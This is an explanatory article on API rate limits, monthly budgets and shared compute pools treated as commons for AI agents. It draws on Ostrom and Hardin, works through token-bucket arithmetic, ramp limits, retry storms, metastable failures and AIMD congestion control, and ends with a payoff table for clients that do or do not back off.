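# API quotas and shared compute pools as commons for AI agents

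## When a shared quota or compute pool is a commons

An API (application programming interface) is the channel through which a program sends requests to a language model, and an API quota is the amount of computation that the model's provider grants to an account. A compute pool is a set of processors that several users share. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, opening files, executing code and reading the results, until it completes a task for its owner, the person or organisation it works for. Many agents often depend on one quota or pool, so one agent's use can slow or stop another's. A shared quota or pool can therefore be compared to a commons, such as a pasture or fishery that many people use and none of them controls. How far the comparison holds depends on which supply the agents share and largely on how that supply renews.

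### Four supplies and how agents use them up

The first supply is a rate limit, a cap on use per unit of time. Anthropic's *Rate limits*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, lists three per-minute caps for each class of model: requests, input tokens and output tokens. A token is the unit of text a model reads or writes, often a word or a piece of one. For Claude Opus 5.5, the lowest standard allowance is 4,000 requests, 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens a minute.

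Anthropic also caps an organisation's monthly spending at $500 on its Start tier, $1,000 on Build and $200,000 on Scale. An organisation that reaches its cap gets no more service until midnight UTC on the first of the next month, unless it obtains a higher limit sooner. Both allowances draw on the provider's capacity, the machines that answer every customer's requests. Some organisations run their own jobs on a GPU cluster, a group of computers with graphics processors, where users compete for processors and memory rather than tokens.

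Agents use up these supplies by making many model calls per task. Answering a question in a chatbot takes one call, but an agent fixing a bug makes one call to decide which file to open, another after reading it, another when a test fails, and so on. Each call normally includes the whole conversation so far. If the conversation starts at 5,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 at each step, the 50th call sends 54,000 input tokens, and all 50 calls together send 1,475,000.

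How many of those tokens count depends on the supply, so an agent can use little of one supply and a lot of another. Providers can cache text that a model has already processed. Anthropic doesn't count tokens read from the cache toward its input limit but still charges for them at a fraction of the base price. If every repeated token in the example came from the cache, the task would use 54,000 tokens of the rate limit, and its bill would fall between the price of 54,000 tokens and the price of 1.5 million.

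The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 demonstration in which nine parallel agents worked on an open-ended AI safety research problem. They ran for 800 cumulative hours and used roughly $18,000 of compute, or about $22.50 per agent-hour. At that rate, nine agents would exhaust the Start tier's $500 in about two and a half hours. The rate is probably high for agents in general, since these ran experiments as well as making model calls.

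### Two tests for a common-pool resource

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for her work on how people govern shared resources, classified goods by two properties. The first is rivalry, which she called subtractability, meaning whether one person's use leaves less for others. The second is how hard it is to keep people from using the good. Common-pool resources, such as groundwater basins and fisheries, are rival and hard to keep people from using. Private goods, such as food and cars, are just as rival, but their holders can easily exclude others. Club goods, which Ostrom preferred to call toll goods, have little rivalry and are easy to restrict; the usual example is a theatre with empty seats. Public goods, such as national defence, have little rivalry and no practical way to exclude anyone.

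Ostrom treated both properties as matters of degree, which turns out to be important for computation.

People often confuse open access with a common-pool resource. Open access describes the rules around a resource, not the resource itself, and means that nobody has the right to keep anyone out. A lake can be open to everyone in one decade and under a village's fishing rules in the next, and it is a common-pool resource in both.

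Ostrom's own examples of shared resource systems include mainframe computers, alongside fishing grounds and irrigation canals, with processor time as the unit that users withdraw. Her distinction between the system and the units people take from it also helps with API quotas, because a provider's usual access controls limit who can enter the system but not who takes which units.

### The tests applied at two levels

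That gate is the API key, a secret string that a program sends to prove that it belongs to an account. Outsiders are easy to exclude because a program needs a valid key to get access, but keys do not divide the quota among agents that share an account. Anthropic sets its limits for the organisation as a whole. An organisation can divide its account into workspaces and cap each one, but by default a workspace has no cap of its own and can use the organisation's entire limit. Switching models does not always help, because requests to Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 all count against one combined limit.

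The two tests give different answers for the same supply, depending on whether the users in question share an account or only a provider.

| Supply | Between holders of one account | Between customers of one provider |
|---|---|---|
| API rate limit | Common-pool once use nears the limit | Private: each account has its own |
| Monthly budget | Common-pool | Private: each account has its own |
| Provider's capacity | Rival at busy times; the account owner can restrain its own agents only | Rival at busy times; the provider can refuse a customer, but customers cannot refuse one another |
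| GPU cluster | Common-pool unless someone assigns shares | Private for machines a customer has reserved; rival for the rest |

The qualifier "once use nears the limit" matters in the first row. Ten agents that together use a tenth of a rate limit do not get in each other's way, so for them the quota is a club good. If more agents or heavier tasks push use near the limit, the quota becomes a common-pool resource, even though its rules have not changed. A budget has less of this slack because every dollar spent is gone for the rest of the month, but the rivalry only hurts if the money would run out before the month ends.

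The provider's capacity is harder to classify. Anthropic describes its limits as "maximum allowed usage, not guaranteed minimums", so a limit of 2 million tokens a minute does not reserve that much capacity for the customer. The error codes an agent receives mostly distinguish the account's limit from the provider's capacity. In Anthropic's *Errors*, code 429 means that the account has hit a rate limit, while code 529 means that the API is overloaded, which can happen when traffic is high across all users. In rare cases, a sharp rise in one organisation's traffic also produces a 429, even when the organisation is within its ordinary allowance. In *Understanding Claude error messages*, a help page for users of the chat product, Anthropic likewise attributes capacity shortages to high demand across the whole system and expects them to pass as demand shifts through the day.

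"Common-pool resource" is a fair description of the customers' position towards one another in this pool, but a poor one of the provider's. At busy times the pool is certainly rival, meaning that one customer's use leaves less for the others. Customers cannot keep each other out, but the provider can refuse, ration or charge as it likes. The pool is therefore more like a fishery whose owner sells permits than the open sea.

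### Who bears the cost

Garrett Hardin made the best-known claim about commons, that their users ruin them, in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). In his example, a herdsman who adds one more animal to a shared pasture keeps all the proceeds from selling it, a gain of nearly +1. The animal also causes overgrazing, but all the herdsmen share that damage, so his own part is only a fraction of −1. He therefore adds the animal, and every other herdsman reasons the same way.

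Suppose an extra unit of use gives its user a benefit b and causes a total loss of c, shared equally by all n users. The user gains overall when b > c/n, and the group loses overall when b < c. Hardin's problem arises when both are true, so that c/n < b < c. This range is wide when there are many users, because c/n is close to zero, and it disappears when there is only one, because c/n equals c.

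Suppose ten agents share a rate limit and are close to its ceiling. One of them splits its task into many simultaneous calls and finishes ten minutes sooner, but delays each of the other nine by two minutes, so the group loses eight minutes overall. If the agents all have different owners, the owner of the agent that split its task gains ten minutes and has no selfish reason to hold back. A single owner of all ten would bear the net loss, and would have the motive and the authority to tell that agent to wait.

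Both versions have the same number of agents, but they differ in whether the party that decides how much to use also bears the consequences. Charging separate owners for use makes each one bear part of them, because it pays for its own tokens. But an owner still pays nothing for the delay it causes others unless the price rises when the system is busy.

Agents with the same owner can still interfere with each other. An agent that sees only its own task may not know that forty others are drawing on the same limit, and it will not leave room for them unless someone designs it to. The problem is a lack of information and instruction, and the ordinary fixes are to tell the agents about each other or put a scheduler in front of the quota. But a company is not always a single owner in this sense. Two departments that share a budget but answer separately for their own deadlines are in much the same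 position as Hardin's herdsmen, even if they use one account.

Separate owners can also avoid overusing a shared resource. In laboratory experiments, Ostrom and her colleagues found that isolated, anonymous people took too much from a shared resource, and that letting them talk reduced the overuse. Hardin's argument applies best to open access, where nobody has made any rules, but an API account always has at least one party that could make them.

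A single owner can now have tens of thousands of agents working at once. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, puts the number at over 30,000. Mint adds that Anthropic analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions during the month. If the two figures cover the same agents, the agents together made about 22,000 decisions a minute, or one per agent every 80 seconds.

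For comparison, the highest standard limit in Anthropic's documentation is 13,000 requests a minute for any one class of model. A decision may not correspond to exactly one model call, and Anthropic's own agents may not run under customer limits, so the comparison is accurate to an order of magnitude at best. At this scale, getting the agents to coordinate is an engineering project even where nobody's interests conflict.

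### Three ways a supply can renew

The grass in Hardin's pasture grows back from the grass that is left, and it is easy to assume without noticing that computing resources renew the same way. This kind of renewal is called regrowth, and it is why overuse can do permanent damage. Dietz, Dolšak, Ostrom and colleagues point out in *The Drama of the Commons* that a fish population may collapse, or a forest may stop regrowing enough trees to replace those that people cut. If S is the stock and H the harvest, the next season starts with S − H plus some growth that depends on S − H. When S − H reaches zero, so does the growth, and the resource is gone for good.

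A monthly budget resets to its full amount on a fixed date, however much of it the agents have spent. Anthropic's spending cap works this way, and so does the monthly cap that customers of the French provider Mistral AI can set on a workspace. According to Mistral AI's *Usage limits*, the provider rejects requests from a workspace that has reached its cap until the next billing period or until the customer raises the cap. Providers' labels don't reliably distinguish budgets from rate limits. Mistral AI lists "tokens per month" among its rate limits, next to tokens per minute, although a monthly total behaves like a budget. An agent that uses up the monthly total on the third of the month leaves the others with nothing for four weeks, whereas reaching the per-minute limit would delay them only briefly.

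Rate limits and processor time refill at a constant rate, regardless of past use. Anthropic uses a token bucket, which continuously refills the available quota up to a maximum. A cluster offers the same number of processor-hours tomorrow no matter how heavily it is used today. Overuse causes queues and refused requests while it lasts, and delayed work can spill into the next hour, but overuse does not reduce the amount supplied later.

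A fisher who leaves fish in the lake adds to next year's catch, but an agent that uses less of a shared quota only leaves more for the others until the reset, when the allowance starts afresh however much was used. Processor time that nobody uses is lost, so holding back helps only when someone else is waiting. A rule that made agents limit their use at all hours would leave machines idle at night without saving any capacity for later.

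The refill rate is fixed only in the short run. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the research organisation's findings, includes a November 2026 estimate that the capacity for running agents' model calls grew 4.6 times in a year, against 2.6 times for compute capacity. Providers achieve this kind of growth by using hardware better and buying more of it, and heavy demand, if anything, gives them a reason to invest. Heavy fishing, by contrast, reduces a stock's ability to regrow. This difference matters when interpreting the fishery games, in which researchers have language models harvest from a simulated stock that regrows. A model that takes too much in these games damages every later round, whereas an agent that uses up a rate limit at noon doesn't affect how fast it refills.

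## How a token bucket limits use of an API

Anthropic uses the token bucket algorithm to refill users' allowances under its API rate limits. Network engineers also use it to control how fast a sender puts data onto a shared line. They call the bucket's units tokens, but "credits" is clearer here because a language model's tokens are pieces of text. One credit may allow one request or one token of text, depending on what the bucket limits.

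### The algorithm and its bound

A token bucket has two settings, a refill rate r and a maximum b. The limiter, the program that decides which requests get through, also stores the bucket's current level B and the time when it last updated that level. When a request that costs S credits arrives, the limiter takes three steps:

1. It multiplies r by the time since the last update and adds the result to B. If B now exceeds b, it sets B to b, and the excess disappears.
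2. It checks whether B ≥ S.
3. If so, it admits the request and subtracts S from B. If not, it refuses the request and leaves B as it is.

*Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a textbook on computer networks, includes an example that works just as well for API requests with its milliseconds changed to seconds. The bucket holds at most four credits and gains one every three seconds. It starts full, and a request that uses one credit arrives every second.

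| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level on arrival | 4 | 3⅓ | 2⅔ | 2 | 1⅓ | ⅔ |
| Level afterwards | 3 | 2⅓ | 1⅔ | 1 | ⅓ | ⅔ (refused) |

Each request uses one credit, and the bucket regains only a third of a credit before the next, so the level falls by two thirds of a credit each second until the sixth request fails. If the sender tried again at second 6, the bucket would hold exactly one credit and the request would pass. OpenAI's limits are stricter than the textbook version because a refused request still counts toward the per-minute limit, according to OpenAI's *Rate limits*.

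The algorithm puts a ceiling on use over any stretch of time. Take an interval of length t, and let B₀ be the level at its start, B₁ the level at its end, X the credits spent and W the credits lost because the bucket was full. Then

B₁ = B₀ + rt − W − X, and so X = B₀ − B₁ + rt − W.

B₀ is at most b, and neither B₁ nor W can be negative, so X ≤ b + rt. A user reaches this maximum by starting with a full bucket, ending with an empty one and never letting it overflow. The internet standard *Controlled-Load Network* (Wroclawski, 1997) uses the same bound to define which traffic conforms to a sender's agreed allowance.

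With r at one credit a second and b at 10, the bound is 11 credits over one second and 3,610 over an hour. The refill rate therefore largely determines long-run use, while b matters mainly for bursts. An empty bucket takes b/r seconds to fill, and staying idle longer adds no credits. In this example, an agent that spends twenty minutes running tests without calling the model comes back to 10 credits, not 1,200.

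### Fixed windows and short intervals

A fixed window is a simpler alternative to a token bucket. Microsoft's *Manage Azure OpenAI Service quota* (2025) describes one for language-model tokens. Azure adds each request's estimated tokens to a running count, refuses further requests once the count reaches the limit, and resets the count to zero every minute.

A user can exceed the intended rate around the boundary between two such windows. If the limit is 60 requests a minute, a user can send 60 at 12:00:59 and another 60 at 12:01:00, or 120 in about a second. A token bucket with r at one credit a second and b at 60 would admit about 61 in the same second. Over a full minute, though, that bucket also admits up to 120, because b + rt is 60 + 60. To get close to 60 in every minute, the provider has to shrink the bucket. With b at 1, no minute can contain more than 61 requests, and no two requests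 can pass at the same instant.

This is one way a limit of 60 requests a minute can become a limit of one per second, as Anthropic and OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* both warn. Another way is to check use over very short windows. Microsoft counted requests over periods of 1 or 10 seconds, so with one-second checks, a limit of 600 a minute admitted only 10 in any second. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its buckets, so developers have to find out by trial how large a burst will pass. Limits are probably this strict because servers have to process a burst when it arrives, and low use during the rest of the minute doesn't help them.

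Short intervals matter for agents because agents often make calls in parallel. Suppose ten agents each send ten calls at the same moment under a limit of 4,000 requests a minute. If the provider enforces that limit by the second, it admits 66 calls and refuses 34, even if those 100 calls, 2.5 percent of the allowance, are all the agents send that minute.

Long windows have the opposite problem. Polli, Martinez and Miller (2026), in *RateLimit header fields for HTTP*, a working draft of an internet standard, give the example of a quota of 10,000 units per 1,000 seconds that is still unused with 10 seconds left. A client that divides the remaining quota by the remaining time will calculate a rate of 1,000 units a second, a hundred times the average that the quota allows. They suggest adding a second limit with a short window.

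### Limits on requests, input and output

Several buckets can apply to the same traffic, and a request then has to pass all of them. In the textbook's example, one bucket allows one packet per millisecond and has room for 1.5, while a second allows one every five milliseconds and has room for six. A sender with a backlog can send seven packets in the first 5.5 milliseconds. The second bucket is then almost empty, and from the tenth millisecond the sender can send one packet every five milliseconds.

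The table gives Anthropic's per-minute limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens, in that order, for three of its models on the three standard tiers.

| Model | Start | Build | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4,000 / 500,000 / 100,000 | 10,000 / 1.5 million / 300,000 | 13,000 / 4 million / 800,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4,000 / 2 million / 400,000 | 10,000 / 5 million / 1 million | 13,000 / 10 million / 2 million |
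| Claude Opus 5 | 1,000 / 2 million / 400,000 | 5,000 / 5 million / 1 million | 10,000 / 10 million / 2 million |

The Start tier's limits of 2 million input tokens and 4,000 requests work out to 500 input tokens per request. Calls to Opus 5.5 that average more than 500 countable input tokens will therefore reach the token limit before the request limit, and an agent that reads a source file or a test log can easily exceed that average. The input limit is five times the output limit in every row, so an agent that writes more than one token for every five countable tokens it reads will reach the output limit before the input limit.

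OpenAI limits requests and tokens per minute and per day, and stops the user at whichever limit they reach first. In its example, 20 requests of 100 tokens each use up a limit of 20 requests a minute but leave almost all of a 150,000-token limit unused. OpenAI applies the limits to organisations and to projects within them, not to individual users, so two people or two agents in one project share the same limits.

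Some models also share a limit. Anthropic applies one limit to the combined traffic of Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and another to that of the four Opus 4 models, but gives Fable 5.2, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 a limit each. OpenAI lists groups of models under a "shared limit". If that limit is 3.5 million tokens a minute, calls to every model in the group count toward it. OpenAI also sets a separate limit for long requests to models that accept them.

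These groupings determine which agents compete for the same rate limit. An agent on Fable 5 can delay one on Fable 5.1, but it doesn't reduce the rate limit available to one on Opus 5.5. An organisation on the Start tier that splits its agents between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 has two allowances of 2 million input tokens. If all its agents used one model, they would share a single allowance.

### How each request is charged

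The admission test requires S, the amount a request will draw from the bucket, when the request arrives. For a language model, S depends on the length of the answer, which nobody knows until the model has written it. Providers handle this in different ways.

Anthropic estimates the input tokens at the start of a request and corrects the estimate while the request runs. It counts output tokens as the model produces them. Developers can cap the length of the answer with the max_tokens parameter, but a high cap doesn't count against Anthropic's output limit. The weakness, at least in principle, is that the limiter can admit many requests before anyone can tell whether the bucket will hold enough tokens for their answers.

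OpenAI deducts tokens from the limit in advance, using the larger of the max_tokens setting and a token estimate based on the number of characters in the request. An agent that sends 5,000 tokens, sets max_tokens to 20,000 and gets 500 back therefore uses 20,000 tokens of the limit. Azure's estimate also includes max_tokens, and Microsoft notes that it differs from the count used for billing, which is calculated after processing.

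When agents share a limit that works this way, setting max_tokens needlessly high takes allowance from the other agents without producing any more text. A tight setting is hard to choose for a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before its answer, because OpenAI counts those steps toward the maximum. If the setting is too low, the answer may be cut off.

Cached input makes a much larger difference. Anthropic first exempted tokens read from the cache from the input limit for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and now does so by default, although tokens written to the cache still count. If L is the input limit and h is the fraction of input read from the cache, only 1 − h of the input counts, so total input can reach L/(1 − h). In Anthropic's example, an organisation with a limit of 2 million tokens a minute and a cache rate of 80 percent can process 2 million ÷ 0.2 = 10 million tokens a minute,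 2 million of them uncached and 8 million from the cache. At 90 percent, the total would be 20 million.

Agents' cache rates can be even higher. In the earlier example of a task with 50 calls, only 54,000 of the agent's 1,475,000 input tokens were new, so its cache rate would be about 96 percent if every repeated token came from the cache. The table shows how many such tasks each Start-tier limit allows per minute, assuming the agent also writes 300 tokens per call.

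| Limit | Used per task | Tasks a minute on Opus 5.5 | Tasks a minute on Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, nothing cached | 1,475,000 tokens | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Input, all repeats cached | 54,000 tokens | 37 | 37 |
| Output | 15,000 tokens | 27 | 27 |
| Requests | 50 requests | 80 | 20 |

Input is by far the tightest limit without caching. Caching makes output the tightest limit on Opus 5.5 and requests the tightest on Opus 5. The way someone writes the agents' prompts can therefore change which resource the agents compete for.

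An agent can also lose the benefit of the cache through a small mistake. A cache stores the model's work on the beginning of a prompt, and according to OpenAI's current guide, any change there prevents reuse of the stored work after that point. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put timestamps and other changing details at the end. In the example above, an agent that changed the top of its prompt at every call would use about 27 times as much of Anthropic's input limit as another agent doing the same task with a stable prompt.

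OpenAI may not offer the same exemption. Under the June 2025 version of its guide *Prompt caching*, cached prompts counted in full toward the tokens-per-minute limit. If that is still the rule, caching makes the agent's work cheaper and faster but doesn't free up any of the shared limit.

### Ramp limits

When Anthropic refuses requests after a sharp rise in traffic, it is applying what it calls a ramp limit. To set this limit, it takes the organisation's highest use of a model in any recent minute and adds a fixed step. Let P be that recent peak, d the step, s a guaranteed starting amount and L the ordinary rate limit. The most that the organisation can use in the next minute is then

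min(L, max(s, P + d)).

Anthropic applies this separately to input and output tokens. The starting amount and the step vary by model, so the following numbers are only an illustration. The error message usually includes the step. Suppose the rate limit L is 2 million input tokens a minute, the starting amount s is 400,000 and the step d is 200,000. Forty agents start work on an account that has been idle all night, and each needs 40,000 tokens in its first minute. Together they need 1.6 million, which is within the rate limit, but the ramp limit allows only 400,000. The account would need eight minutes of steady growth before it could use the full 2 million.

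Once traffic reaches 1 million input tokens a minute, OpenAI advises customers to increase it by no more than 50 percent every 15 minutes. At that pace, going from 1 million to 10 million takes six increases, or an hour and a half.

Under a ramp limit, heavy use in one minute raises the amount the organisation may use in the next, up to the rate limit, whereas heavy use of a fishery or a plain token bucket never leaves more for later. The increase applies to every agent on the account, so an agent that works steadily through a quiet hour makes it easier for others to start.

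A ramp limit based on recent peak use could give an organisation a reason to waste computation. If it expects a rush at nine, it could send pointless requests beforehand to keep its recent peak high. These wouldn't have to be continuous, because Anthropic looks at the highest single minute. Cheap repeated prompts wouldn't work, because tokens read from the cache don't count toward a ramp limit. Refused requests wouldn't work either, because the limit rises only with successful use. The organisation would therefore have to pay for the extra requests, but other customers would bear part of any resulting delay at a busy time.

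All of this is inferred from the rule and is not a documented practice. Most organisations would surely find it easier to start their agents a few minutes apart. Anthropic recommends starting bulk jobs slowly, and it exempts its Message Batches API, a service for work that can wait, from ramp limits. But in May 2026, when it called these restrictions acceleration limits, it advised customers to "maintain consistent usage patterns", which a customer could do by sending unneeded requests during its quiet hours.

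### What an agent can see

The provider returns several pieces of information with its responses, mostly in headers, short labelled fields that accompany the text:

- An error code when it refuses a request. Anthropic uses 429 for rate limits, ramp limits and its monthly spending cap, with more specific codes to tell them apart. OpenAI sends 429 when traffic grows too quickly and 503 when the model itself is overloaded.
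- A retry-after value, which is the number of seconds to wait before another attempt. Some refusals lack it, including those for Anthropic's spending cap, where waiting a few seconds would be useless.
- The limit, the amount remaining and the time until the allowance is full again. Anthropic gives these for requests, input tokens and output tokens, and rounds the remaining tokens to the nearest thousand. OpenAI gives them for requests and tokens, sometimes with separate figures for the project.

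An agent can usually send its next request before the allowance is full. A bucket that refills at 2 million tokens a minute gains about 33,000 a second, so even from empty it can cover a 20,000-token request in 0.6 seconds.

This information goes to the program running the agent, and the language model receives it only if the program passes it on. OpenAI's official software libraries also retry many refused requests automatically. A task may therefore take a minute longer without any indication to the model that the limit was the cause.

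None of the headers identifies who else is using the quota, but an agent can sometimes work out how much the others have used. Suppose it sees 1.2 million input tokens remaining, uses 50,000 and sees 900,000 remaining six seconds later. The bucket gained 200,000 in that time, so the others must have used about 1.2 million + 200,000 − 50,000 − 900,000 = 450,000. Polli and colleagues treat a similar calculation as a privacy risk, because a malicious client could probe a shared quota to learn about another user's traffic. But an agent can't tell from the total whether there is one heavy user or forty light ones, or whether their tasks are urgent or nearly finished.

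Polli and colleagues warn that the remaining amount isn't a reservation. When agents share a limit, the amount can be out of date before an agent acts on it. If ten agents each see that 1 million tokens remain and each request 200,000, together they ask for twice what the bucket holds, even though each checked first.

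## What happens when many agents draw on one rate limit

Agents that share a rate limit will sometimes request more than it allows. A few refusals do little harm by themselves, and the outcome depends mostly on what the refused agents do next.

### Twenty requests for ten credits

Suppose a bucket holds 10 credits and gains one a second, and each request uses one. Twenty agents each send a request at the same moment. Ten succeed, and the other ten retry every second until they succeed. At second 1 the bucket has regained one credit, so one of the ten retries succeeds, then one of nine at second 2, and so on until the last agent succeeds at second 10. By then the agents have made 20 + (10 + 9 + … + 1) = 75 attempts for 20 successes.

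The 55 refused attempts don't slow anyone down, because the bucket gains one credit a second however often the agents ask. But if a refused attempt also used up a credit and the level could fall below zero, the 20 requests would take the bucket from 10 to −10. A second later it would be at −9, ten retries would take it to −19, and from then on it would lose a net nine credits every second. No agent would ever succeed again, although the ten waiting requests need only ten credits.

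This lockout can also happen without negative balances. If the limit is 60 requests in any 60 seconds and refused requests count toward it, ten agents that each retry once a second make 600 attempts in that time, so the count stays above the limit. If the count instead reset to zero every minute, all ten would get through at the next reset.

OpenAI counts refused requests toward the rate limit and warns that resending the same request continuously "can prolong the problem". It doesn't publish the exact rule, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a full lockout is possible. Anthropic doesn't document whether refused requests count. It warns only that a retry before the retry-after time may fail.

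### Backoff and jitter

The usual remedy is exponential backoff, in which a client typically doubles its wait after each failure. In the example, the ten refused agents would retry at seconds 1, 3, 7 and 15 until they succeed. The bucket gains one, two, four and eight credits in the intervals before those retries, so one agent succeeds on the first retry, two on the second, four on the third and the last three on the fourth. The table compares this with retrying every second and with a scheduler that sends ten requests at once and then one a second.

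| Behaviour | If refusals are free | If refusals cost a credit |
|---|---|---|
| Retry every second | 75 attempts, finished at second 10 | Never finished |
| Double the wait each time | 49 attempts, finished at second 15 | 87 attempts, finished at second 127 |
| Send in turn under a scheduler | 20 attempts, finished at second 10 | 20 attempts, finished at second 10 |

When refused requests use no credits, backoff reduces the number of attempts, but the agents take five seconds longer to finish. If refusals do use credits, the agents finish only with backoff, because the waits eventually grow long enough for the bucket to refill above zero.

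Doubling the wait still leaves the agents retrying together, ten at second 1 and nine at second 3. Jitter, a random addition to each wait, spreads the retries out. A retry-after header can itself synchronize clients, because those that receive the same value and obey it exactly will all come back together. OpenAI therefore tells developers to treat the value as a minimum and add a small random delay.

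Jitter spreads requests only across the window it's given, though. Ten retries scattered over one second still share about one new credit. Avoiding refusals would take a spread of about ten seconds, but an agent can't see how long the backlog is. Doubling the wait after each refusal is a rough substitute for knowing, because several refusals in a row suggest a long backlog.

Retries can also multiply without anyone intending it. If a software library makes three attempts per request, the program using it makes three attempts per step, and a supervisor runs the program up to three times, one failing request can turn into 27. OpenAI recommends turning off the library's retries or counting them in the program's own limit.

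In *ContinuityBench*, Pandey and Singh (2026) tested software that moves a conversation to a second model provider when the first one fails. They ran into a retry storm, an overload that clients sustain by resending refused or failed requests. With 100 conversations running at once, retries at a fixed interval kept the second provider's rate limit exhausted and locked the conversations out. Exponential backoff with jitter solved the problem. Pandey and Singh call this remedy both necessary and sufficient, but "necessary" seems too strong, since a queue in front of the provider would probably have worked too. They work for Metriqual, which has its own version of such software.

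### Overload that outlasts its cause

A retry storm can continue long after the original surge has ended. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulate a server that can answer 35 requests per time step and clients that send 30 new ones. The clients resend any unanswered request every four steps. The server catches up after a small surge, but after a large enough one, the backlog keeps growing even when the clients are again sending only 30 new requests per step.

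The tipping point is a queue of roughly 140 requests, which the server takes four steps to clear at 35 a step. With a longer queue, clients resend before the answer arrives, so every new request brings at least one copy, and the server receives at least 60 requests a step. Suppose a surge raises demand to 65 a step. If it lasts three steps, it leaves a queue of 90, which then shrinks by five a step. If it lasts six, it leaves a queue of at least 180, which keeps growing by at least 25 a step after the surge ends. The server then wastes much of its capacity on copies of requests it has already answered.

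In *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "metastable failure" for overload that persists in this way. They distinguish stable systems, whose load is low enough for them to recover from a temporary overload, from vulnerable ones. A vulnerable system can run normally until a trigger, such as a surge, overloads it and a sustaining effect, such as retries, keeps it overloaded. The researchers regard the sustaining effect as the root cause because many different triggers can start it. Brooker (2021) thinks their list of triggers covers only a fraction of the possible ones, which is another reason to address the sustaining effect.

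Operators often choose to run vulnerable systems for their efficiency. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a database that can handle 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90 percent of requests, the system can serve 3,000 a second, but if the cache fails, all 3,000 reach the database. An organisation that relies on cached input to stay within its API limit takes a similar risk. At the 80 percent cache rate in Anthropic's example, a change to the top of a prompt that all the agents share could suddenly raise demand to five times the limit.

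Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and identified 21 metastable failures, including four each at Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. Retries sustained more than half of them. The outages lasted 1.5 to 73.5 hours, and in over 55 percent of cases engineers recovered by cutting load directly, for example by dropping requests. The reports were often vague, so classifying the failures took some judgement. Companies also mostly publish reports on severe incidents. *Analyzing metastable failures* (2025), by employees of a large cloud company, describes such failures as rare and says ordinary protections handle the vast majority of cloud failures.

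Cutting the load may not restore an overloaded service. Huang and colleagues describe a test at Twitter in which a long queue used up memory, so the service spent more time freeing memory, which slowed the work and lengthened the queue. The success rate was still falling after operators had cut the load to more than 20 percent below its pre-peak level. It eventually stopped falling but stayed below the service's target until they restarted the service.

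A token bucket that doesn't count refused requests can't fail this way, because those requests use none of the supply. The danger arises when failed work uses capacity, either because refusals count toward the limit or because a server keeps working on a request after the client has given up and sent another. An agent that loses its progress at the 40th call of a task and starts again also wastes capacity, because it has to repeat 40 calls that all draw on the shared limit.

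Even when retries keep agents from getting useful work done, the quota still refills at the same fixed rate, so full service can return once someone stops the retries.

### Adding slowly and cutting by half

Backoff determines when to resend a single request. An agent with a continuous stream of requests also has to choose how fast to send them, usually without knowing what the others are doing. Chiu and Jain (1989), in *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance*, studied this problem for computer networks. In their model, the network tells its users only whether it is overloaded. If xᵢ is user i's current rate, the rule they recommend is

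xᵢ → xᵢ + a when the network has room, and xᵢ → b·xᵢ when it is overloaded,

where a is positive and b lies between 0 and 1. Engineers call this additive increase and multiplicative decrease, or AIMD.

In this example, two clients start at rates of 2 and 8 under a limit of 10, with a = 1 and b = ½. Each adds 1 to its rate while their total is at or below the limit, and halves its rate when the total exceeds the limit. The last column is Chiu and Jain's fairness index, (Σxᵢ)² / (n·Σxᵢ²) for n users, which equals 1 when all rates are equal and 1/n when one user has everything.

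| Stage | Client A | Client B | Total | Gap | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 0.74 |
| One increase | 3 | 9 | 12 | 6 | 0.80 |
| Cut | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Three increases | 4.5 | 7.5 | 12 | 3 | 0.94 |
| Cut | 2.25 | 3.75 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.94 |
| Three increases | 5.25 | 6.75 | 12 | 1.5 | 0.98 |

Each cut halves both rates and the gap between them, so their ratio and the fairness index stay the same. The index improves during the increases, because adding 1 to both rates raises the lower one by a larger proportion. If the clients subtracted a fixed amount instead of halving, they would alternate forever between A at 2 and B at 8, and A at 3 and B at 9. If they multiplied for both increases and cuts, B's rate would always be four times A's.

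AIMD leaves some capacity unused. In the example, the total moves through 6, 8, 10 and 12, so if the provider refuses everything above the limit, the clients get an average of 8.5 out of 10. Smaller increases and cuts would reduce the swings, but the clients would respond more slowly to changes in load.

Chiu and Jain assume that all users receive the same signal at the same time. Gorinsky and Vin (2002), in *Extended Analysis of Binary Adjustment Algorithms*, call this a well-known unrealistic assumption, and it is especially unrealistic for an API, where only the agent whose request fails receives the 429. If the clients are at 3 and 9 and only the slower one is refused, its rate drops to 1.5 and the gap grows from 6 to 7.5. The halving in the table is therefore a best case, though over many rounds the client that sends more requests will probably get more refusals, which brings the rates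 back together.

### When one client refuses to back off

Chiu and Jain also assume that users cooperate. TCP, the protocol that regulates much of the internet's traffic, behaves much like AIMD when avoiding congestion, but a selfish sender can run software that ignores the rule. So can a client on a shared API limit.

Suppose A follows the rule but B holds at 8 whatever happens. A's rate soon alternates between about 1 and 2, so A gets 1.5 on average. If B instead kept adding 1 at every step, the total would stay above the limit and A would keep halving its rate towards zero. The table shows what a client gets if each either backs off or holds at 8, assuming refusals fall equally on both when both hold.

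| | Other client backs off | Other client holds at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Client backs off | 4.25 | 1.5 |
| Client holds at 8 | 8 | 5 if refusals are free, 0 if they cause a lockout |

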